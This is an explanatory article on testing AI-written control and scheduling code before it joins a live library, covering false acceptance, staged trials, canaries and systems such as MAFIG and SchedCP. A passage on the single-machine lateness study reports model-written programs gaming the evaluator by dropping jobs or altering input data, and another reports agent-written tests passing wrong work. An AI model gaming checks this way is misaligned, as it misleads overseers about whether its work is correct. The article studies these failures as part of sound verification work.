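# Testing AI-written control code before it joins a running scheduling or industrial control system

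## What is a live function library, and why test a model's code before it enters one?

In a scheduling or industrial control system, a function library is the stored set of functions that the running system calls to make decisions. One function might take a list of arriving ships and return a berth for each, while another might take a level sensor reading and return a valve setting. Engineers used to write all of these functions. In some systems, a large language model, which is a program trained on text and able to write code, now writes or revises them, sometimes while the system is running. The library is live, meaning that the system may use a new function, for example to move a crane, within minutes of its being added.

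A mistake in this kind of code can have physical consequences. The US standards agency NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) covers the machines and programs that monitor and control physical equipment. It attributes many of their differences from ordinary office computing to the fact that their logic acts directly on the physical world. The risks it lists include harm to people, damage to the environment and lost production.

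### Splitting a scheduler into functions

In *Reactive Scheduling of Integrated Quayside Operations Under Uncertainty*, Wijesooriya, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2025) describe three planning problems on a container port's quay. Berth allocation sets where each ship lies and for how long, quay crane assignment sets how many cranes work on it, and quay crane scheduling sets the order of each crane's tasks. A programmer can split the scheduling code into one or more functions for each problem and have a main program call them in turn.

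Scheduling programs for warehouses and aircraft carriers can be split in the same way, into functions that plan a path, choose a storage slot or allocate a support vehicle. In *MAFIG*, Zhao, Si and colleagues (2026) describe a system that rewrites its own scheduling functions in emergencies. They built libraries of eight core functions for a port, 15 for a warehouse and 25 for a carrier's flight deck. Splitting a program this way can keep repairs small. If a crane breaks, a model needs to read and edit only the function that deals with cranes.

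Decisions about the quay itself are harder to separate. Xu, Li and Luo (2026) explain in *Robust Metaheuristics under Uncertainty for Berth Allocation and Quay Crane Assignment* that the berth plan limits where cranes can work, the number of cranes determines how long a ship takes, and that time determines when the berth is free again. Their model requires the crane-hours given to a ship, multiplied by the hourly rate of one crane, to cover the ship's workload. Suppose a ship has 900 containers to move and each crane moves 25 an hour. Three cranes need 12 hours and two need 18. If the berth function has assigned that stretch of quay to another ship from hour 12, one missing crane delays the other ship by six hours. Xu and colleagues warn that a change to a berth position or a crane that looks good locally can cascade through later ships in this way.

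### PLCs, scans and the plant

A scheduler may assign crane 3 to a certain ship, but a programmable logic controller (PLC) usually runs the motors. A PLC is a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machines. It repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and writes its outputs. Each pass through this loop is called a scan and typically takes no more than tens of milliseconds. The equipment and process that the outputs act on, such as a motor, a conveyor and the box on it, are together called the plant.

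The current edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61131-3 (IEC, 2025) defines one textual language for PLCs, Structured Text, and two graphical ones, ladder diagram and function block diagram. Structured Text, which looks much like the older language Pascal, is plain text and so suits language models. Researchers have built several systems that generate it from written requirements.

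Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, a set of simulated tasks for testing such programs, give a small example of what can go wrong. A program tells a gripper to close on a workpiece, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow that day, though still within its specified range, the lift goes up and the workpiece stays behind. In Structured Text the difference between a program with this weakness and one without it can be a couple of words:

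```
LiftUp := CloseTimer.Q;                 (* raise when the wait ends *)
LiftUp := CloseTimer.Q AND PartHeld;    (* ...and only if a sensor


reports a held part *)
```

The extra condition is an interlock, a requirement that must be met before a machine may act. A more familiar interlock keeps a motor off until its guard is closed. Both versions of the code issue their commands in the correct order, and with a fast gripper, nobody watching the machine could tell them apart.

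### An action, a parameter or a piece of code

A model connected to a system like this can propose a single action, a change to a parameter, or code.

An action is an order for one moment, such as sending crane 3 to the ship at berth 2. A dispatcher can check it against what is on the quay, and once the crane has moved, the order has no further effect. A parameter change alters a number in existing logic, such as the safety margin between cranes or the weight the schedule gives to waiting time, and it lasts until someone changes it back. A bad value, such as a safety margin of zero, can do real damage, but an engineer can define the allowed range beforehand and enforce it with one line of code. Zhao and colleagues observe that adaptive schedulers have typically changed only parameters and policies, and have had no means of revising their own core logic.

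Code has no such allowed range. A new function can do anything the programming language and its permissions allow, and it stays after the incident that prompted it. Zhao and colleagues keep such functions so that the system will cope better with similar emergencies. But a similar emergency may still differ from the breakdown the model wrote the function for. It may involve a longer ship, a different broken crane or two broken cranes at once. A check on an action covers the only case in which anyone will use it, whereas a check on a function has to cover calls that have not happened yet.

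Other functions also come to rely on it. The berth function plans around handling times that depend on the crane function's output, and an engineer may later tune the yard trucks to match. Removing the crane function after a few weeks therefore affects the berth plan and any truck settings tuned to it, as well as the crane plan.

### A crane-assignment function, before and after

Take an imaginary terminal with six quay cranes on one rail, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right. Cranes on a shared rail cannot pass each other. The terminal's library holds a function called `assign_cranes`, which the scheduler calls for each arriving ship. (A separate function looks after the safety margin.)

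```
assign_cranes(ship, cranes):                      # old version
    chosen = []
    for c in cranes, nearest to ship first:
        if c.busy:
            continue
        if any crane in cranes, not in chosen,
           stands between c and ship:
            continue
        add c to chosen
        if size(chosen) == ship.cranes_needed:
            return chosen
    return WAIT
```

The loop works outward from the ship. It skips busy cranes and any crane that would have to pass another to reach the ship. A crane already in `chosen` doesn't count as an obstacle, because it is going to the same ship. If the loop runs out of cranes, the function returns `WAIT` and the scheduler tries again later.

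Now the drive of crane 4 burns out and the crane stops dead on the rail. It has no job, so its `busy` flag is off, and `assign_cranes` goes on giving it to ships. The scheduler sends the function and a report of the breakdown to a model, which returns this:

```
assign_cranes(ship, cranes):                      # revised version
    cranes = [c in cranes where not c.failed]     # new line
    chosen = []
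    for c in cranes, nearest to ship first:
        if c.busy:
            continue
        if any crane in cranes, not in chosen,
           stands between c and ship:
            continue
        add c to chosen
        if size(chosen) == ship.cranes_needed:
            return chosen
    return WAIT
```

The repair is one line long and reads well. It stops any ship from getting crane 4 again. When the other cranes are idle, a ship at the left end that needs three cranes gets 1, 2 and 3, and a ship at the right end that needs two gets 5 and 6. All of this is correct, and a terminal could run for days with the repair in place.

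Then a bigger ship berths at the right end and needs three cranes. The loop takes cranes 5 and 6, then moves outward to crane 3. The obstacle test doesn't detect crane 4 in the way, because the new line has removed it from the list the test searches, so the function returns 5, 6 and 3. Crane 4 is still on the quay, and crane 3 hits it unless the PLC on crane 3 has a collision interlock. With an interlock, crane 3 stops short and the ship has only two cranes, which for the 900-container ship above means 18 hours instead of the 12 in the berth plan.

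The fault appears only when a ship needs more cranes than are available on its side of the failed crane. A correct fix would keep every crane in the list and change the first test to `if c.busy or c.failed`. Crane 4 would then get no work but would still count as an obstacle, and the big ship would get `WAIT` until somebody lowered its requirement to two cranes.

Two models from the crane-scheduling literature help show why this mistake is easy to make. *A Decomposition Approach to Solve The Quay Crane Scheduling Problem* (2016) uses a non-crossing rule under which, for any two tasks under way at the same time, the lower-numbered crane must be on the lower-positioned task. Cranes 3, 5 and 6 satisfy that rule because crane 4 has no task and so is not compared with them. Wijesooriya and colleagues' model for rescheduling after a breakdown tracks the position of every crane, including idle ones,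 but it treats the breakdown as a limit on the crane's work and has no constraint that keeps the broken crane in place on the rail. That is reasonable if the crane can still move aside.

Some cannot. AbdElsalam (2026), in *The Consequences of Container Vessel Collisions with Quay Cranes*, studied a terminal where a ship hit two cranes and forced their wheels off the rail. The terminal secured the wrecks on the quay, and they obstructed two working neighbours. Over the next six months those neighbours handled over 60% fewer containers than before. (The collision had also pushed the wrecks into one of them, so the blocked rail may not explain its whole loss.)

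*AI-Generated Code*, Armenta's article for control engineers, describes how a generated program can compile, work well under normal conditions and fail when an exception occurs. The model revised `assign_cranes` in response to an exception that had already happened, a broken crane, and the revision handles most of the consequences.

### The gate and its two errors

The gate is the procedure for deciding whether a revision like this enters the library. It starts with a candidate function, a new or revised function that a model has proposed and that is not yet in the library. The candidate goes through a trial execution, a run away from live operation or on a small and reversible part of it, which in practice may take several stages. The gate then compares the results with a pass criterion, the stated condition for admission, and admits or refuses the candidate.

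A weakness in any of these parts can let the crane fault go undetected. For example, the trial might replay last month's arrivals with crane 4 out of action. If no ship that month ran short of cranes on its own side of crane 4, the faulty revision behaves exactly like the sound one, so no criterion can distinguish them. If such a ship does appear, but the criterion only requires that no ship receives a failed crane, the faulty revision still passes.

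A gate makes a false acceptance when it admits a faulty candidate, and a false rejection when it turns away a sound one. For example, a gate that requires average waiting time to be no worse than before the breakdown could well reject the correct repair of `assign_cranes`, because five cranes cannot always do the work of six.

The builders of a gate can test it for both errors by running it on programs whose quality they already know. Kim and colleagues did this for the evaluator that judges programs in their simulated plant. They wrote 72 programs that met the task requirements in different ways from the reference solutions, and the evaluator accepted them in all 378 runs. They also wrote 542 programs with deliberate faults, and each one triggered the rule meant to catch it. These tests provide good evidence about the faults they thought of, but little about a fault like the missing crane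 if nobody had thought of it.

Making a gate stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so how strict it should be depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose that a false acceptance does harm *A*, a false rejection does harm *R*, and a candidate that has finished its trial still has probability *p* of being faulty. Admitting the candidate does less expected harm than rejecting it when *p* × *A* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *R*. If a false acceptance is 100 times as harmful as a false rejection, *p* has to be below about 1%. If an emergency makes a false rejection ten times as harmful as before, the threshold rises to about 9%.

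Rejecting the revised `assign_cranes` during an emergency can do harm, because the old version stays in service and keeps assigning ships to a broken crane. Zhao and colleagues point out that a slow response lets a disruption spread through the rest of the schedule. At the terminal that AbdElsalam studied, the average wait for a berth rose from a little over five hours in the quarter before the collision to nearly 14 hours in the next quarter and more than 19 in the one after. Better scheduling could have prevented only part of that delay, since no software could have put the two cranes back on the rail. The harm from rejecting new code also depends on what else the port can do in the meantime. If a dispatcher can assign cranes by hand for an afternoon, testing can take that long.

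## How does a scheduling system that rewrites its own functions decide what to keep?

Zhao and colleagues designed MAFIG for emergencies that cannot wait hours for a fix. On average, it finds and rewrites the functions an emergency affects in a third of a second or less. Each rewritten function then goes through what they call "system trial execution" and joins the library if it passes. Zhao and colleagues describe the rewriting in detail but say almost nothing about the trial.

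### From an emergency to a new function

In preparation, a large language model in the cloud first reads the scheduler's rules, module descriptions and code, then splits the scheduler into small "atomic" functions and writes specifications for them. The functions and their specifications make up the function library.

When an emergency occurs, a small local model, the Perception Agent, receives a description of it in ordinary language, along with the current state of the system and the specifications. For each function *f* in the library, it estimates the probability that the emergency affects *f*. It selects every function for which that probability is above a threshold τ:

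affected functions = { *f* in library : *p*(*f* | emergency, state, specifications) > τ }

If τ is too low, the system rewrites functions that were fine, and the gate has more candidates to test. If τ is too high, the system can miss a function that needs repair, and the gate won't catch it because it only tests functions that the system has rewritten.

A second small model, the Emergency Decision Agent, revises the selected functions or writes new ones. In a flight deck example from Zhao and colleagues, the system receives a message that a hydraulic vehicle has a new position, a maintenance vehicle and an oxygen vehicle have broken down, and there has been an explosion across a few squares of the deck grid. The Perception Agent picks out the relevant functions, the Emergency Decision Agent edits them, and the system produces a new schedule.

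Both agents are small so that they can run on site. Calls to a cloud model take time, and they send sensitive operating data outside. But small models are worse at this kind of repair, so Zhao and colleagues train them on examples from a large one. For the Emergency Decision Agent, the large model writes a repaired version of a function, and a comparison with the original marks the stretch of code that changed. Training then penalizes mistakes inside that stretch more heavily:

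loss = − Σ *wᵢ* log *P*(token *i* | earlier tokens) / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is λ, usually greater than 1, for tokens (words or pieces of words) in the changed stretch, and 1 for the other code. Suppose a function has 200 tokens and the repair changes 10 of them. With equal weights, the repair carries 5% of the total weight, and the small model mostly learns to copy. With λ = 10, the repair carries about 34%.

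### The results

Zhao and colleagues tested MAFIG on simulated emergencies, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, for both agents. They compared it with the same model on its own and with four much larger models. GLM-4.7 had the highest success rate of the four larger models in all three settings.

| | Port | Warehouse | Flight deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions in the library | 8 | 15 | 25 |
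| Test emergencies | 199 | 398 | 642 |
| Kinds of emergency | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| MAFIG, success rate | 98.49% | 94.97% | 97.50% |
| MAFIG, average time | 0.33 s | 0.23 s | 0.19 s |
| MAFIG without the special training | 62.81% | 55.53% | 48.91% |
| Small model alone | 25.62% | 25.87% | 17.45% |
| GLM-4.7, success rate | 89.95% | 86.18% | 83.49% |
| GLM-4.7, average time | 27.44 s | 40.75 s | 32.06 s |

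MAFIG failed on 3 emergencies at the port, 20 in the warehouse and 16 on the deck. The port figure in particular could easily be a few points off.

Narrowing the task clearly helps. The untrained small model does more than twice as well when it repairs only a few selected functions as when it works on the whole scheduler. The comparison with the large models is harder to interpret, because they had to reason about the whole scheduler too. Zhao and colleagues did not test GLM-4.7 with the Perception Agent giving it only the affected functions.

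In the row without the special training, the small model gets no training on emergencies at all, so the row shows the combined effect of training and weighting. A separate comparison with ordinary fine-tuning isolates the effect of weighting. With 70 port examples, ordinary fine-tuning reached 90.97% and the weighted version 95.97%. With 90 deck examples, the figures were 81.31% and 89.40%. The weighting helps, but most of the improvement comes from training on the examples.

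### MAFIG's gate

The final part of the procedure that Zhao and colleagues give for MAFIG amounts to this:

```
for each affected function f:
    new = rewrite f, or write a new function
    run new in a system trial
    if new passes:
        library = library + new
```

They don't define the trial or the pass criterion, so "system trial execution" could mean very different tests. The trial might run the scheduler once, on the ships now waiting, and require only that it finishes without an error. The faulty `assign_cranes` would pass that test. Or the trial might simulate a month of arrivals with crane 4 dead on the rail and check whether other cranes hit it, which would probably expose the fault.

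Zhao and colleagues don't define "success" either, and one table labels the same percentages "accuracy". If they count an emergency as a success when the new code passes its trial, then 98.49% is an acceptance rate, and it includes every false acceptance. If they judged success in some other way, it matters a great deal how many of the 39 failures the gate caught, because it may have let anywhere from none to all 39 of the bad repairs into the library.

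Zhao and colleagues do not report how many candidates their gate rejected, or any run with the gate switched off. Either would help to show how much the gate contributed to the success rates. Their experiments measure the value of splitting the scheduler and of training the model, but the gate could have contributed a lot or nothing at all. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026), an audit of admission rules for generated code, recommends reporting both false acceptances and false rejections for any such rule.

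The response times leave out the trial. For the 199 port emergencies, the Perception Agent took 18.63 seconds in total and the Emergency Decision Agent took 46.35. These add up to 64.98 seconds, exactly the total that Zhao and colleagues divide by 199 to get 0.33 seconds per emergency. The warehouse and deck totals are also the sums of the two agents' times. MAFIG is about 80 times as fast as GLM-4.7 in the port, but if both needed a proper trial that took 30 seconds, MAFIG would take about 30 seconds and GLM-4.7 about 57. A port operator would then have much less reason to prefer the small model for its speed, and might do better to work on the trial.

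If a candidate fails, the procedure goes on to the next function without trying again, falling back to something simpler or calling a person. The old function presumably stays in service, so in the crane example ships keep getting crane 4. By contrast, *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a skill library, which stores procedures for software agents, where an item stays a candidate until it has a passing result on every required test. An operator can also choose to have a person approve every admission.

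The loop also admits functions one at a time. Suppose a repair needs changes to both the crane function and the berth function, because ships will now take longer to unload. If the crane function passes and the berth function fails, the library keeps only the crane change, and the berth plan still uses the old handling times. *Learning by Doing* avoids this by admitting a group of related changes together or not at all.

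Finally, the update is a union, which adds the new function to the library and removes nothing. A function that turns out to be bad therefore stays in the library. A revised function sits alongside its earlier version, so the scheduler needs a rule for which one to call. Libraries that only grow are common in this field. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveyed 124 papers on skill libraries for AI agents and found that the simplest systems only add or refine skills. Li argues that a growing library eventually needs some way to remove, merge or demote skills.

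### Who or what judges the code

Li's examples of an add-only library include *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an early system for playing the video game Minecraft. The language model GPT-4 writes a program for each task, such as making a stone shovel. The game runs the program and returns any errors, along with messages such as a note that the player needs two more planks. A second copy of GPT-4 then checks the player's state to determine whether the task is done. If it is, the program joins the library. If not, the second copy suggests a fix and the first tries again. After four rounds without success, the system moves on to another task.

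This gate is simple, but Wang and colleagues specify all of it. The trial is a run in the game, the oracle is the second copy of GPT-4, and a failed program gets more attempts. The library also helped Voyager make a diamond pickaxe in a new world. It succeeded in all three attempts with the library, after 19 rounds of prompting on average, compared with two of three attempts and 36 rounds without it. Still, a program can enter the library after a single success in a single place, which is tolerable in Minecraft because a bad program wastes only some game materials.

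When a model acts as the oracle, its tests can be wrong. In *OpenSkill* (2026), an agent writes its own tests as a stand-in for the real ones. The two sets of tests disagreed on 33 tasks. In 25 of them, the agent's tests passed work that failed the real tests, often because they checked the format of an answer and not the calculation behind it. In the other eight, the agent's tests failed correct work, five times because its testing process broke down. These 33 cases come from one system, so they can't establish a general rate of false acceptance.

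Scheduling functions are relatively easy to judge because a program can calculate much of what makes a schedule good. *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs* (Çetinkaya, Büyüktahtakın and colleagues, 2025) covers one of the simplest scheduling problems, in which a single machine has to process a list of jobs, each with a processing time and a due date. The aim is to minimize the total time by which jobs are late. A language model repeatedly rewrites the function that orders the jobs, and a fixed evaluator runs each version on 10,000 simulated problems of 25 jobs. A version is saved to a database only if it gives valid results within a time limit.

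In early trials, some of the model's programs lowered the lateness without making better schedules. Some left jobs out or scheduled the same job more than once. For example, if three jobs need five hours each and are due at hours 5, 10 and 10, any schedule that includes all three is at least five hours late in total, but a program can avoid all lateness by dropping the third job. Other programs changed the processing times and due dates, which gave them better results than the true optimum.

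Çetinkaya and colleagues added two guards. The evaluator now gives a very high penalty to any schedule with missing or repeated jobs, and the programs can no longer alter the input data. The prompt also tells the model to schedule each job exactly once and leave the data alone. A port could use the same guards, since a berth function that omits a ship also reduces the average wait. But Çetinkaya and colleagues wrote them after seeing programs go wrong in preliminary trials, where bad schedules did no harm. They could also compare results with optimal schedules and know that any score better than the optimum was an error, whereas nobody is likely to know the optimum for a busy port during an emergency.

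Their database also serves a different purpose from MAFIG's library. It supplies material for a search that lasts up to 72 hours, and no live machine calls the functions in it. Weak programs can therefore stay in the database, though the search uses them less often. In one run, the average total lateness fell from about 6,400 to 4,680. In another, which started from a stronger rule, it fell only from 4,362 to 4,355. Afterward, the researchers tested the best function from each of these runs on problems with up to 500 jobs. A person could similarly select and test a function before a crane uses it, but that would take longer than a third of a second.

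### How much difference a gate makes

*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of experiment that MAFIG lacks. It uses a library of short programs that intervene when an AI agent is about to make a familiar mistake, such as answering a question before reading any source. A model analyzes recent failures and proposes new programs, each of which must pass two checks.

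A mechanical check first confirms that the program parses, contains two required functions, runs on nine made-up situations without an error, and returns the right kind of object. A teacher model then scores the program on five points, including whether it addresses a recurring failure and whether it steps in at the right moment. A program that refines an existing category needs a weighted score of at least 0.60, and one that opens a new category needs 0.75. A program that scores between 0.42 and 0.60 goes back for revision.

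Liu and colleagues then removed the checks and measured how many web-search questions the agent answered correctly:

| How the library grew | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| With both checks | 60.3% |
| No growth | 59.3% |
| With the mechanical check only | 48.8% |
| With the teacher's review only | 47.2% |
| With no checks | 36.3% |

Letting the library grow with no checks lowered accuracy by 23 points compared with leaving it alone. With only one of the two checks, accuracy still fell by at least 10 points. The mechanical check accepts programs that run but don't help, while the teacher accepts programs that sound sensible but crash. With both checks, growth raised accuracy by one point, or about six more correct answers out of 600, which could easily be chance.

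I would put limited weight on the exact figures. They concern web search, and according to an appendix, this training run used a lighter procedure without teacher review, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

The drop from using only one half of a gate is still a warning for MAFIG, whose trial resembles the mechanical check if it only checks that new code runs. Liu and colleagues address the problem of two versions by having the system load only the latest one and keep the older ones on disk for inspection.

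*FlowEvo* (2026) reports a much milder effect. Its agent carries out household tasks in a simulation. When the experiment flipped 20% of the labels that the gate relied on, the success rate fell from 85.6% to 83.8%, a difference within the noise. After admitting a skill, the system keeps comparing attempts with and without it, and stops using skills that make results worse. Wrongly admitting a skill matters less when the system can safely learn from the mistake, but with a crane the first sign of a mistake may be a collision.

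The choice of test cases also matters. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) tested a gate for written instructions to a coding agent by giving it candidates of known quality. The gate kept none of 20 useless instructions and none of five harmful ones, but only two of four good ones. The result for the harmful ones is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three that reached the agent did so mostly on tasks it was already failing, where an instruction couldn't do further damage. MAFIG could have the same problem. The scheduler already handles an emergency badly, so a trial on that emergency alone can show that new code fixes it, but is a poor test of whether the code damages ordinary operations.

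*FINSKILLOPS* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about company filings. The system keeps a new skill only if it improves accuracy on the cases it is meant for and every protected case that the system previously got right stays right. A port could protect a set of ordinary days in the same way. That would catch many careless edits, but it would catch the faulty `assign_cranes` only if the set also included a day with a broken crane and a ship short of cranes on its side.

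## What stages does new code pass through before it controls anything real?

A port can put the revised `assign_cranes` through several trials, starting with the quickest, and drop it at the first failure. Most bad code then uses only a few seconds of computer time, and only code that has passed every other trial is tried on a real crane. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) call this an evaluation cascade in *AlphaEvolve*. Their system, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, can run each new program on a small scale first and give it harder tests only if the early results are promising.

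### From the compiler to the quay

Eight stages cover most of what an operator might do. The costs below are rough and exclude the work of building each stage.

| Stage | What it needs | Cost per candidate | Risk to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing and compiling | A compiler | Seconds | None |
| Static analysis | Rules to check the code against | Seconds to minutes | None |
| Isolated execution | A sandbox and some made-up inputs | Seconds to minutes | None, unless the code escapes |
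| Replay | Records of past inputs | Minutes | None |
| Closed-loop simulation | A model of the plant | Minutes to hours | None |
| Controller hardware with a simulated plant | A spare controller and a simulator that can keep up with it | Hours to days | Very low |
| Shadow run | A live data feed and a log | Days to weeks | Low |
| Canary deployment | A part of the plant that can run separately, monitoring, and a way back | Days to weeks, plus any damage | Real, but mostly limited to that part |

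Parsing and compiling show whether the code is valid in its language and, in many languages, whether it uses the right types of data. The faulty `assign_cranes` passes these checks.

Static analysis examines code without running it. General tools look for mistakes such as reading a variable before setting it. Engineers can add rules for their own system, such as requiring any function that assigns cranes to search the full list of cranes for obstacles. That rule would catch the faulty `assign_cranes` in seconds, but someone has to think of it first.

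The next stage runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits its time, memory and access to files and networks. The open-source coding agent in *CodeEvolve* (2025) evaluates every candidate this way. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve for HPC use cases* describes a setup that runs each candidate as its own short-lived job on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). A sandbox exposes crashes, endless loops and excessive memory use. The faulty function passes this stage because it quickly returns a well-formed list of three cranes.

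Replay feeds the candidate recorded inputs, such as last month's ship arrivals, and compares its decisions with those of the old function. This is an easy way to test the code on realistic inputs, but the inputs don't change in response to the candidate's decisions. If the candidate sends crane 3 to a different ship at 2 p.m., the recording still has crane 3 at the original ship at 3 p.m. From then on, the inputs no longer match the quay as it would be under the candidate's decisions.

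Closed-loop simulation avoids this by letting the candidate's outputs change a simulated plant, whose new state supplies the next inputs. In the simulation, crane 3 runs into crane 4 if the simulator keeps an out-of-service crane on the rail and a big enough ship arrives. Engineers can simulate such a ship as often as they like.

After that, the code can go through hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which a real controller runs it while a simulator sends sensor signals and receives commands. This exposes faults that depend on the controller, such as a program that runs too slowly to finish within a scan. The simulator has to run at the controller's pace, so a simulated day usually takes a real day. If the port connected crane 3's PLC to a simulated rail, the test would show the collision interlock stopping the crane while the scheduler kept planning for three cranes.

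A shadow run gives the candidate live inputs and records its outputs without acting on them. It exposes the candidate to inputs that the recordings and the simulator left out, such as a ship whose record has no length. A dispatcher reading the log could find a ship assigned cranes 5, 6 and 3 and see the problem before any crane moved. Because the plant still follows the old function, a shadow run is no better than replay at showing the effects of the candidate's decisions. The main risks are that the candidate slows down the live system or that someone leaves its outputs connected.

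A canary deployment puts the candidate in control of a small part of the plant, under close monitoring. At the port, the new function might assign cranes at one berth for a week. Its decisions now affect other functions, machines and people, so this is the first stage that can reveal those effects or do serious damage.

Depending on the berth chosen, the fault could stay hidden for the whole week, at the left end, or show up as a collision, at the right end. A canary is much better suited to faults an operator can undo, such as a slow schedule.

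### eBPF and sched_ext

An operating system also has a scheduler, which decides which processor runs each task and for how long. A bad scheduler can freeze a computer, but a restart usually fixes it, so researchers can try AI-written schedulers on real machines. Two features of Linux make this practical.

The first, eBPF, lets the kernel, the core of the operating system, load small programs while running. Code in the kernel can corrupt memory or crash the whole machine, so Linux's verifier checks each program before it runs. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, the verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the values each variable could have. If a number lies between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it is over 20, the verifier follows one branch with a range of 10 to 20 and the other with a range of 21 to 30. It rejects any program that might never end, read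 memory that hasn't been set, or access memory outside its permitted area. It analyzes at most one million instructions, so it can also reject a sound program that is too complicated to check.

The verifier doesn't check whether a program does its job well. *eBPF Documentation* describes it as a safety tool that does not inspect what programs are doing. A scheduler that always picks the newest task could pass, even though older tasks might wait forever. The verifier can also have bugs, and Trail of Bits' *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (2023) calls it a single point of failure that is fundamentally hard to test.

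The second feature, sched_ext, lets a set of eBPF programs act as the scheduler. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, an administrator can turn such a scheduler on or off at any time, and the kernel returns to its default scheduler if it detects an error or a stalled task. In partial mode, only tasks set to use the new scheduler run under it, which gives an administrator an easy way to run a canary.

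Sandle (2026) reports in *How Google uses eBPF to boost RPC performance at scale* that Google runs its own schedulers, now through sched_ext. In late 2023, the sched_ext project's automated tests ran each scheduler in a virtual machine for 30 seconds and killed the machine after 60, in case the kernel had crashed or hung. Tests this short can be repeated after every change, but they would miss a fault that takes two minutes to develop.

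### SchedCP

*Towards Agentic OS* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SchedCP, a system in which language models choose, adjust and write Linux schedulers. The researchers began by asking the coding agent Claude Code to write a simple first-come, first-served scheduler from an empty folder, with full permissions. One attempt in three worked. That attempt took 33 minutes and cost about $6, and the scheduler it produced was slower than the default on some workloads. The agent also needed administrator rights and could have crashed the machine during testing.

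SchedCP gives the agent a set of tools in place of those rights. It has a library of schedulers with notes on how each has performed, and every new scheduler has to pass through these steps:

1. The kernel's verifier checks that the program is safe for memory and will end.
2. Static checks written for schedulers look for logic faults such as unfairness and starvation, in which a task never gets to run.
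3. SchedCP compiles the code and runs it in a micro virtual machine, a small and quick-starting one, with tests of correctness and performance.
4. If the code passes, SchedCP issues a signed deployment token, a digital permit to install it.
5. The scheduler starts as a monitored canary. If performance drops, an automatic "circuit breaker" brings back the last good scheduler.

When a step fails, the agent receives the results and can fix the code, try another approach or give up. The design has no replay of recorded workloads and no shadow run, so a scheduler goes from a virtual machine to live use on part of a system.

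Zheng and colleagues tested SchedCP with the model Claude Opus 4, running each case three times and averaging the results. In the first two benchmarks, the agent chose and configured existing schedulers:

| Benchmark | Linux default | First choice | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the Linux kernel, time | 13.57 s | 8.31 s | about 7.6 s |
| schbench, delay that 99% of wake-ups stay under | 40.3 ms | 46.1 ms | 19.1 ms |
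| schbench, requests per second | 910 | 741 | 1,452 |

The agent's first choice of scheduler for schbench, a test of how quickly tasks wake up, made both measures worse. Only measurements on a real machine could show this, because the scheduler worked but didn't suit the job. Such a drop in performance should trip the circuit breaker, but Zheng and colleagues don't say whether it did.

The agent wrote new schedulers for eight batch workloads, each with 39 short tasks and one long one. It chose to run the longest task first, which cut the total time by 20% on average. For example, if two processors have four one-minute tasks and one four-minute task, starting with the long task finishes everything in four minutes, while leaving it until last takes six. The same rule would make a laptop slow to respond, because short tasks such as handling a key press would wait behind long ones. A static check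 for unfairness therefore has to accept this scheduler for batch work and reject it elsewhere, and Zheng and colleagues don't explain what rules their checks use.

SchedCP also reduced the time for each round of generation from 33 minutes to 2.5 and the cost from $6 to $0.50. All these experiments measure speed and cost. Zheng and colleagues didn't plant faulty schedulers to see which step would catch them, and they don't report how many candidates each step rejected or whether any canary failed. Their results are good evidence that an agent can find faster schedulers, but the only support for the safety of the five steps is their design.

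It is also unclear how much of the design exists as software. The project's October 2025 page, eunomia-bpf's *SchedCP*, describes the project as experimental and lists seven tools. One creates and verifies schedulers, and others start, stop and monitor them. None of the tools issues a token or runs a canary.

The early steps have probably become easier to pass since then. Zhang (2026) reports in *MorphSched* that AI-generated schedulers compiled, passed the verifier and stayed stable in tests on a real kernel, all without manual edits to their code.

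### ALLSTaR and real radio equipment

A mobile phone base station divides radio capacity among its connected devices, often every half millisecond. In *ALLSTaR*, Elkael, Polese and colleagues (2025) had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read research papers on this scheduling problem and turn their methods into working code.

The code first runs on an ordinary server. Unit tests, small tests of individual behaviors, check it for endless loops, memory writes outside the permitted area and schedules that allocate more capacity than exists. Next, it runs on a real 5G network in a laboratory, where it only has to let devices connect and receive some data. If either step fails, the model that wrote the code gets an error report and tries again. Once the code passes both steps, a second model compares it with the original paper, and longer tests measure its performance.

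The laboratory network has a commercial radio unit and five modems. Two modems have a clear line of sight to the radio, one is in the next room with a good signal, and two have weak signals. Each scheduler goes through two tests. In one, every modem receives a steady stream of data, and total demand exceeds the network's capacity. In the other, data arrives in bursts. Each test runs ten times for seven minutes, so testing one scheduler takes 140 minutes and testing a set of 18 takes about 42 hours.

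The server is less realistic than the laboratory, but it can show whether a scheduler becomes too slow when it serves many devices, which the laboratory can't do with only five modems. Elkael and colleagues used the server to simulate up to 1,000 devices and found that every scheduler could handle at least 350 within the time limit.

Elkael and colleagues generated code for each of 14 published schedulers five times. All 25 programs for the five simpler schedulers were correct. The other nine schedulers are designed to keep delays below a target, and the success rates they reported imply that only 16 of those 45 programs were correct. The other 29 passed the unit tests and the basic radio test but didn't match the scheduler's published description. One common mistake was to assume that the base station would call the scheduler every 10 milliseconds instead of every half a millisecond.

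The second model correctly reported the errors in about 25 of the 29. Its scores out of ten were less useful because most faulty programs still scored around 8 and correct ones around 9. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a test that only checks whether devices connect would be just as likely to miss them.

After correcting the code, Elkael and colleagues compared the 14 schedulers and four standard ones on the radio network. Several published methods did badly:

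- One called Lean Scheduler starved at least one device in 70% of the steady runs and in all of the bursty ones. (A device counted as starved if it couldn't connect or went more than 30 seconds without data.)
- Of the nine schedulers with delay targets, only two got 99% of the priority devices' data through within 50 milliseconds. In a harder test with a different target for each device, one of those two starved devices in every run.
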